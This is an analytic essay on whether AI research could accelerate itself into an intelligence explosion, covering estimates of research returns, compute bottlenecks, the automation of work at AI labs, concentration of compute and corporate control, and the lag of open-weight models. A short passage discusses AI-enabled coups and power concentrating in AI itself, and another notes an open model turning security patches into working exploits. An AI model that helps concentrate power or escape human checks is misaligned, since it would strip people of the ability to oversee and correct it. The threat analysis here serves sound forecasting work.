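| Tenth doubling | 15.7 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 months |
| All ten doublings | 91 months | 45 months | 26 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. At *r* = 0.8 they take less than eight years, so software can still improve a lot when *r* is below 1. At *r* = 1.2 they take just over two years, and the equation gives infinitely good software less than nine months later.

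### Why growth would stop short of infinity

Forecasters who use this equation don't expect anything to become infinite. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, and if *r* stayed above 1 for only two more doublings, the explosion would be a brief spurt.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that the equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every improvement took effect at once, but developers have to design, train and test a system before they can use it to build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, computers design faster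 computers, so the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. If no cycle can be shorter than some minimum, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

Ord's correction changes the timing of the growth more than its scale. Suppose a system has a quality of 2 and adds the square of its quality in each cycle. Under continuous feedback, it would reach infinity halfway through the first cycle. In separate cycles, it goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million. Training runs for the largest models can now take three months or more, and at three months per cycle, these four cycles would take a year. The lack of a vertical asymptote would matter little to people living through this, but they would have several months of warning. Developers could shorten the cycle by repeatedly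 improving one model after its initial training, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

### Estimates of *r*

AI does not yet do all of its own research, so nobody can observe *r* directly. Researchers infer it by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the effort put into it grew. The most cited early estimates come from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, uses the study's value of about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the same results as inconclusive, though possibly high enough for hyperbolic growth.

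In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues averaged the exponents behind these figures, which gives 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and AI would be improving ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation.

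But the 90% intervals around the three estimates begin at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, so in two of the areas the data are compatible with growth that fades. Ho and Whitfill call the evidence in this debate "shakier than most people realize". They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area. Compute also grew rapidly over the same years, and some gains credited to ideas probably came from more compute, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make those estimates too low.

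An influential 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and asked whether *r* exceeded 1. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) starts instead from how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, which is easier to measure today. Tadepalli also rejects the usual treatment of research effort as a single quantity. That treatment implies that enough first-year students could outdo the best researcher in the field, and enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

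Tadepalli separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the work each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Efficiency gains alone produce huge numbers of AI workers held up by the tasks only people can do, while capability gains alone spread the same compute over more tasks. Each has its own *r*, and the lower one determines whether growth accelerates. Using METR's time horizons for capability and published estimates for efficiency, Tadepalli estimates *r* at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations.

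The model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, so its 49% is not quite the chance of an explosion. Tadepalli's result about what drives the uncertainty is more useful. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing everything else in the model would remove 24%. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but happens in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

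During steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both triple each year, so *r* is 1. But the estimates of algorithmic progress it lists range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, for all the methods that go into a model. If effort still triples each year, the low estimate gives an *r* of about 0.4 and the high one about 2.1. The evidence is therefore centred close to the dividing line of 1, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

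### The objection that experiments need compute

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips. Twenty million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists express this with a formula in which compute for experiments, *K*, and thinking, *L*, can replace each other only partly:

research output = (½ *K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½ *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

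If *ρ* is negative, neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other. With *ρ* at −0.2, an unlimited supply of thinking makes the second term vanish, and output rises by a factor of ½<sup>−5</sup>, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives about the same figure, 30, for how much an unlimited number of superintelligent AIs could speed up AI software progress.

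A cap of 30 rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows a year of progress in about 12 days. The objection rules out an explosion in any practical sense only if *ρ* is more negative. The cap is 4 at −0.5 and 2 at −1. Epoch AI, which has pressed this objection, concedes that it knows of no good estimate of *ρ* for AI research and reasons from other parts of the economy.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether thinking can replace compute in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their estimates, it can if small experiments are enough, but not if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In the second case, software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion.

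The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If developers can train the same test model with half the compute, they can run twice as many tests, so both inputs in the formula double. This works as long as the test model stays the same size. If developers use the more efficient software to train larger frontier models, and the test models must grow in proportion, they can't run any more tests than before. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already sometimes extrapolate from small runs to large ones, and that AI researchers might find better ways to do so.

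Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of released models. Researchers would be unlikely to use so much compute on experiments if they could learn as much by thinking harder. This makes the objection more plausible for today's human researchers, but it doesn't show that better researchers couldn't manage with fewer experiments.

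### Thorstad's case against the singularity

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion should be considered unlikely unless stronger evidence appears. In an interview with Jacob Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he says the hypothesis requires AI's intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of people.

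According to Harris's summary of the paper, Thorstad gives several reasons for doubt. Good ideas get harder to find. Chips kept up with Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put in vastly more researchers and money, and by one estimate research productivity fell eighteenfold. Progress in AI also depends on many components, and a single slow one can hold back the rest. Finally, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

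Thorstad also rejects the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could not, but this comparison shows only that the proportion held at one point, and an intelligence explosion would require it to hold at every higher level of intelligence.

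The equation already includes much of this. *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and growth still accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*. Commenters on Harris's summary made a similar point, citing economic models in which growth accelerates despite strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can replace most workers and the economy can turn its output into more AI. Thorstad replied that he had never thought diminishing returns were decisive. He considered them one of several reasons to demand a strong argument, and he thought nobody had supplied one.

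The transistor figures are a stronger objection to some versions of the feedback than to others. If explosive growth comes from running more copies, each copy can stay as clever as before. Ord observes that such models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. But if Tadepalli is right that copies of a mediocre researcher can't replace a good one, AI must also become more capable, and slow returns from hardware would matter a great deal.

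Thorstad complains that people now retreat to a weaker hypothesis, in which AI reaches human level without accelerating far beyond it. He is right that this is a different claim and needs its own evidence. A singularity-style future lies between this hypothesis and the stronger one. It requires AI-driven acceleration that lasts long enough to transform society, but not a machine a thousand times cleverer than Einstein. So *r* has to stay above 1 only for a limited time, and Chalmers's proportion doesn't have to hold forever.

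When Thorstad began writing around 2021, there was little to measure. The estimates of *r* published since then fall on both sides of 1, so they don't provide the strong evidence he demands, but they are hard to reconcile with his default view that a singularity is unlikely. AI researchers have generally been closer to his view. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, their median probability of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI was 20%, and it had barely changed between surveys.

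### What AI has done for AI research so far

AI companies have automated a good deal of their own work in the past two years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and since 2025 have let agents write and edit whole files. AI wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

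OpenAI reported an equally steep rise, saying in July that the share of its research compute used by AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These are measures of use, and heavy use doesn't guarantee faster progress. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in progress, based on an internal index of AI capability that, according to Decrypt, had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment.

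A company can automate much of its work and still speed up only a little. Suppose AI does 26% of the work, its share at Anthropic, and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole project then goes about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). New ideas also get harder to find, which slows research, so a modest gain may only keep progress steady. Faster coding helps even less, because programming is only part of research.

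In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help was a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. This need not contradict the company's October finding, because AI can produce much of the progress without speeding it up, and newer models may have begun to speed it up in the weeks between. But the October report relied on a measured index, while Kavukcuoglu was discussing a run of new products, so the report deserves more weight until the index changes.

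AI is clearly good at the parts of research that are easy to check. In its November report, METR found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimization tasks, but its staff did not find the evaluations that models designed useful. Companies' own tests had similarly uneven results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but seldom solved complex debugging problems.

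AI could therefore speed up some parts of research and then stall. Suppose AI speeds up the software that runs calculations on chips. If this software already runs at 50% of the possible speed, it can get at most twice as fast. Training would then depend on methods that AI had not improved, and the acceleration would end. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

They also tested whether the loop as a whole sustains itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If each index point raised research productivity by 100%, a given proportional gain in algorithms would raise the index by about 6.5 times as much as the loop needs. Each point therefore has to raise productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to accelerate on its own. Judging by what engineers say about their productivity, each point has raised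 it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. It seems to be getting stronger.

I wouldn't rely on that 60%, because it assumes an *r* of 1. If algorithms are really improving tenfold a year and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. Google's steady index is evidence against that. Engineers' reports of their own productivity are also unreliable, ranging from 1.4–2 times in a METR survey to about four times at Anthropic. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

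### Whether slow adoption would limit the effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products that use them and the spread of those products through the economy. The last stage moves only as fast as organizations, laws and habits change. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around electric motors. According to the summary in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

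The figures for 2026 mostly support this view of the economy so far. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data reported by Fortune. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In November the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains in the US "debatable and not large".

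People have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, although probably fewer than 10% of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America used these systems. By September, OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users. Turning that use into output requires reorganization, which is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

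However, their argument doesn't apply to the feedback loop. An AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for anyone else to give permission or reorganize, and its staff are unusually willing to adopt it. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. Narrow abilities could accelerate while the rest of the economy barely grew, especially if the broad ones need data that companies can collect only slowly, from laboratories or hospitals.

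Slow adoption of AI protects society less from harms that can spread without wide adoption. Chan and colleagues compare viruses, which copy themselves, with vaccines, which people must manufacture and inject one patient at a time. Hackers with an AI that finds software flaws can attack hospitals before those hospitals modernize.

Falling costs also tend to shorten delays. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold annual reduction, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if the best models stopped improving, today's most expensive abilities would become cheap, and companies that can't justify using them now would have a reason to try. This makes large effects likely, but over a decade rather than a year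 or two.

An explosion in AI research could therefore happen without a singularity-style future, at least for several years. I think the adoption argument is the best reason to expect such a gap, but nobody has seen how quickly organizations adopt an AI that can do most of the reorganizing itself.

### Measurements that would show acceleration

The most informative figure would be the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If better software keeps halving that compute about every 4.5 months while research effort grows as before, progress is steady. If the halving time fell to four months, then three and a half, without faster growth in compute or staff, the most likely explanation would be that AI was speeding up AI research. Outsiders can't check this now, because developers have published little about the compute used to train their models since 2024.

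*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the average number of people each patient infects. In AI, the number is above 1 if an improvement in one development cycle leads to a larger one in the next, and below 1 if it leads to a smaller one. It can rise above 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can be fast for other reasons while it is below 1. To get early warning, researchers therefore have to measure how much each improvement contributes to the next.

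Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is a first estimate, and a controlled trial would improve it. A company could give some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much they discover. A productivity gain above 15% for each point on the index, confirmed at more than one company, would mean the loop probably sustains itself. If the gain stayed near 9% through 2027 despite much better models, bottlenecks would probably be the reason.

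Developers could also test the compute objection by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra chips to others. It would be cheaper, though less reliable, to ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. If extra staff without extra chips produced almost nothing, software alone could not cause an explosion. Companies would also have to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, since there are no public data on spending on agents.

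Google DeepMind's index is a simpler test, because the company has already published a reading that shows steady growth. If the index rose faster in 2027, after allowing for compute, that would support what Kavukcuoglu said in November. The time between model generations also matters. If developers still needed months to train each new system, growth would come in steps, according to Ord's argument, and society would have at least those months between steps.

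Productivity and profit are better tests of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than numbers of users. If McKinsey's 37% began to rise quickly and national productivity statistics followed within a year or two, adoption would be slowing AI's effects less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If both stayed flat while AI research sped up, the explosion would be real but confined to a few companies.

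## Whether the most capable AI stays in few hands

If AI research speeds itself up, the speed-up will start inside particular companies, and the argument that a singularity is the default assumes those companies will keep what they gain. They could keep the compute, the most capable models, the profits, and the authority to decide what to build and release. Different groups can hold each of these. At the end of 2025, five companies owned most of the world's AI compute, yet anyone could download a model only a few months behind the best.

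### Who has what at present

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer uses for research, training and serving customers, regardless of who owns the chips. It measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

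| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the compute then running worldwide at about 16 million, which would give the five developers 38%. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the world total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to half. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap, so either could have been ahead. Budgets have grown a lot since then. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly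 triple what it spent in 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most capable models, but Anthropic, at least, has so far had trouble turning that into profit. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and that Anthropic would have made a profit without them. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, which Nolan thinks may reflect competitors' lower prices.

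Much of Anthropic's revenue goes to its suppliers. Compute and infrastructure cost it $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It has committed $895 billion to future purchases and leases, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists about $161 billion for Broadcom, $110 billion for Amazon, $121 billion for Google and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX, both of which train rival models.

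Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. When it went public in November, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares privately, and Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If frontier AI becomes very profitable, the companies that own the chips will collect a good part of the money whichever developer wins.

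### Who decides at the companies

Authority is in the fewest hands. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public set up a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and belongs jointly to its seven co-founders. Buyers of ordinary shares split the other 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The founders decide by majority how to cast their vote, so any four of them control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

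A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Shares intended for business partners carry no general voting rights, so a supplier may have little formal say over a company that could not operate without its chips.

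When most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes this as an old defense against hostile takeovers.

Even fewer people control other developers. Elon Musk kept control of SpaceX when it went public, and Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes at Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic justifies its own arrangement by saying that investors might push it to put profit before its mission, and in the filing it warns them that its choices may hurt their returns. But founders with this much control can also ignore investors who want more caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives the example of Meta, which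 for years resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings, and agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

Founders and lawyers wrote the charters, investors accepted them, and legislators could restrict them. Nothing about neural networks requires these arrangements, so this is where the critics have their strongest case that people created the present distribution of power and could change it.

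### Why the technology might concentrate power

According to the argument that the technology itself concentrates power, only companies with enormous revenue or very patient investors can afford to stay at the frontier, and the best models bring in the revenue to build the next ones. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share offering raised another $81.3 billion.

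Epoch AI's figures on compute fit this account. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in each of the previous two years, while the world's tripled in 2025. If the two companies started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share after *t* years would be 20% × (4/3)<sup>*t*</sup>. It would double in about 2.4 years and reach 80% in just under five.

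Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the trend can't continue for long, since nobody can use more chips than exist. As the two companies approached that limit, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. So this mechanism would leave AI concentrated but remove one reason for its fast progress.

The AI Now Institute points out that in early 2023 a group of new companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, seemed ready to disrupt the technology industry. Two years later, it says, the leading companies had barely changed, and the newcomers among them depended on Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The institute is right about the dependence, but Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and is now worth more than $1 trillion. A newcomer can evidently reach the frontier, as long as an established company supplies the chips.

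In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compares AI with the personal computer. In the 1960s computers were huge machines made by companies such as IBM, and many people on the left hated them. A group of California hobbyists thought computers could free people if they became small and cheap, and in the 1970s they became both. AI has moved the other way, toward ever larger data centers, because more compute makes models more intelligent. Barak worries that concentration of power, whether in a few organizations or in AI itself, "could be the 'default path'". He accepts the scaling laws but denies that they determine who controls the resulting AI, and argues that legislators, institutions and ordinary people can trade some efficiency for freedom.

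Barak also rejects the argument that safety requires a single trustworthy controller. Governments have often used real dangers to justify taking away liberties, and Barak doubts that centralized means can lead to a decentralized future.

Automated research makes the question more urgent. Forethought, which produced some of the work on intelligence explosions, has also studied AI-enabled coups. A person who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Capable AI systems could do their work, so a handful of people with sole access to the best systems might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. The danger shrinks if other people have systems nearly as good.

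### How closely followers trail the leaders

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 gap averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements of the lag range from about three to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and judged it similar overall to a closed OpenAI model from six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb (2026) found a lag of 3.4 months for the same model on a different index, counting back to the first closed model with an equal score. Despite this short lag, the gap in scores was wide because the leading closed models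 had jumped ahead in the meantime. GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model already scored 60.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag in hacking skills had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7, whereas in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven. The type of test seems to matter more than the date. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth, and the headline figure of four months may understate the lag.

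Catching up with the leading AI models has taken far less compute than training them did. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and released it in January 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Musk's xAI had released half a year earlier, is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about 86 times as many. Yet Kimi scores 148 on Epoch AI's index and Grok 147. GPT-5, at 150, took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi. Epoch AI marks its compute figures for both American models as speculative, but even a large error would leave Kimi's far lower. The cost of repeating a known result falls quickly, even as training costs rise for whoever goes first.

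One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The leading developers sell these outputs to the people copying them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation but hasn't disclosed how much revenue comes from it. Distillation also leaves followers dependent on the leaders, because they can't copy a model that its developer keeps to itself.

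Some of the leaders release open-weight models themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two days later, scored 150. Customers can sometimes save a lot by accepting a somewhat weaker model, which limits the leaders' profits. In January 2025 Epoch AI found that R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Google also offers open-weight models, called Gemma, but it still owns more AI chips than any other company and holds a large stake in Anthropic.

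Downloaded models need chips to run on. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers. An organization with an equally good model and a thousandth of the chips could run 20,000, which is a lot for a university but too few to compete with OpenAI. Access to new open models also depends on developers choosing to release the weights. Alibaba released the weights of earlier models, but Epoch AI lists its Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service.

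### Arguments for spreading AI widely

Ramez Naam contrasts two ideas of a safe future with powerful AI. In the "singleton" version, the most trustworthy people happen to build a superintelligence first and design it well. In the "plural" version, billions of people have access to many models, and they check one another. Naam argues that plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for people's freedom and well-being, while fear of runaway AI relies on untested assumptions. He therefore thinks anyone who wants a singleton should have to prove their case.

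This argument is about what people should want, and it gives no reason to expect that they will get it. The history also fits AI imperfectly. One reader replied to Naam that nobody would welcome a diversity of nuclear and biological weapons. Epoch AI has since found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. Naam expects accidents and misuse but thinks concentrated power would be worse. That may be right, but it depends on how much harm a widely available model can do, which grows as models improve.

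Alex Komoroske, a former product manager at Google, makes a larger concession in his Cosmos Institute essay *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, granting that the cost of models may make their centralization unavoidable. But he argues that companies don't have to combine the model with a store of everything they know about each user, who then can't leave without losing it. He wants people to own that record and use it with any provider. This would help customers bargain with AI companies and might reduce the companies' profits. It would do little about an intelligence explosion, which would happen inside a company before any customer was involved.

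### What a four-month lag means at different speeds

A follower's lag in months doesn't show how far behind it is unless the leader's speed is known too. If the leader's effective compute grows *G*-fold a year and the follower takes the same path *m* months later, then

leader's effective compute ÷ follower's = *G*<sup>*m*/12</sup>

| Follower's lag | Leader grows 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 100-fold a year |
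|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4-fold gap | 2.2-fold gap | 4.6-fold gap |
| 7 months | 1.9-fold gap | 3.8-fold gap | 15-fold gap |
| 10 months | 2.5-fold gap | 6.8-fold gap | 46-fold gap |

Aschenbrenner measured roughly tenfold growth a year, and METR's time horizon has recently grown about as fast. At that rate, if the leader's horizon is 27 hours, a follower four months behind would be at about 12.5 hours. If the horizon doubled only every seven months, the follower would be at about 18 hours.

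In the equation for AI research done by AI, this gap depends on the returns to research, *r*. In the earlier example with *r* at 1.2, the leader's software after the first doubling is 1.9 times as good as that of a follower four months behind. After the tenth doubling, about two years later, it is 6.6 times as good as that of a follower still four months behind. If *r* is 0.8, the gap shrinks from 1.8-fold after the first doubling to 1.2-fold after the tenth. A lead of constant length therefore becomes more valuable only if research accelerates.

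The lag could also grow if the leader kept its best models for its own research. If a developer held back each new model for three months, a public lag of four months would mean an actual lag of seven. With hundredfold growth a year, the gap would then be 15-fold instead of 4.6-fold. This is plausible, since a company would have good reason to use a model that excels at AI research before selling access to rivals. The lag would shrink if researchers changed employers, companies published their methods, or someone stole the model, as China does in *AI 2027*.

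How much a gap between models matters depends on what people use them for. A business that uses AI to answer letters may be content with a cheaper model that is four months behind. An army or a hacker competes directly with an opponent, so a modest advantage can decide the result. Fast progress therefore threatens the balance of power between states, or between a company and its government, more than it threatens competition in ordinary markets.

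### Fast but widespread, slow but concentrated

Fast progress could still spread widely. If growth rose from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, followers would have to cut their lag from four months to two to keep the gap at 2.2-fold. That would probably require leaders to release models almost as soon as they finished them, or governments to make them give others access. Neither is happening on that scale, and the lag on Epoch AI's index grew by about a month between October 2025 and May 2026.

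Control of AI could also be very concentrated if progress is slow. The five largest owners raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63% to 71% in less than two years, although open-weight models were only about three months behind at the end of that period. If growth fell to threefold a year, a four-month lead would amount to only a 1.4-fold gap, and models would become nearly interchangeable. Companies would then compete mainly on cheap chips, existing customers and the personal records that worry Komoroske, most of which the largest companies hold. A funding crash could have the same effect, because companies that borrow to rent out chips would fail before Alphabet did.

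The premise that AI stays in few hands therefore needs its own evidence. An intelligence explosion would make concentration more likely, because the same lag would give the leader a larger advantage. Even then, control by a few is more likely than control by one. No developer has even a third of the five leaders' combined compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, and a rival four months behind in an explosion would still be dangerous to the leader. Forecasts that one company or government will take sole control need a further reason, such as a long period of secrecy or a state takeover.

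### Signs of a widening or closing lead

Forecasters should watch the open-weight lag together with the speed of progress. If METR's horizon keeps growing tenfold a year and the lag on Epoch AI's index stretches to seven months, the gap in horizon between leading and open-weight models will grow from 2.2-fold to 3.8-fold. If the lag fell below three months at the same speed, the gap would be under 1.8-fold and the leaders would have little advantage to protect. Private tests deserve more weight than public ones, because a lag that closed on public benchmarks but stayed at eight to ten months on private ones would mostly show that followers had optimized for the public tests.

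It would be even more useful to know when developers first use new models internally, but companies seldom publish those dates. If the delay before release grew as models got better at research, the lag outsiders measure would be shorter than the real one.

The quadrupling in Epoch AI's illustration implies that OpenAI and Anthropic together will use 20% to 27% of the world's compute at the end of 2026. A higher figure would mean compute is concentrating faster than in the illustration, and a figure still below 20% would mean the rest of the world is keeping up. The five largest owners' share of chips matters separately, because they can gain control of them even while the number of developers grows.

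Prices are the best evidence on profits. Anthropic's operating margin, adjusted for stock-based pay and donations, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. If it rose well above 19% while Anthropic stopped cutting prices, that would show that customers couldn't find a good enough substitute. If Anthropic kept cutting prices and its margin stayed flat, that would mean competition from followers such as GLM and Kimi was limiting its profits.

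Authority will change less often, and the best evidence will come from a conflict. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace a majority of Anthropic's directors. If it ever did so against the founders' wishes, and they accepted the result, that would show that a check in a charter can restrain the people who wrote it.

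## Whether the forecast helps bring itself about

Some of the founders, investors and officials who decide how AI develops act on forecasts about it. A self-fulfilling forecast changes people's behavior and so helps make itself true. In a bank run, customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals make it fail. The supposed sequence for AI is longer. Investors who believe that AI will soon transform the economy pay for chips, and talented researchers join the companies that own the chips. The money and talent produce better models, which make the forecast look right, and more investors join.

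A forecast can also come true because it discourages people who would have resisted the outcome. Or it can prevent that outcome by warning people, as *AI 2027* was presumably meant to do.

### Moore's law as a shared target

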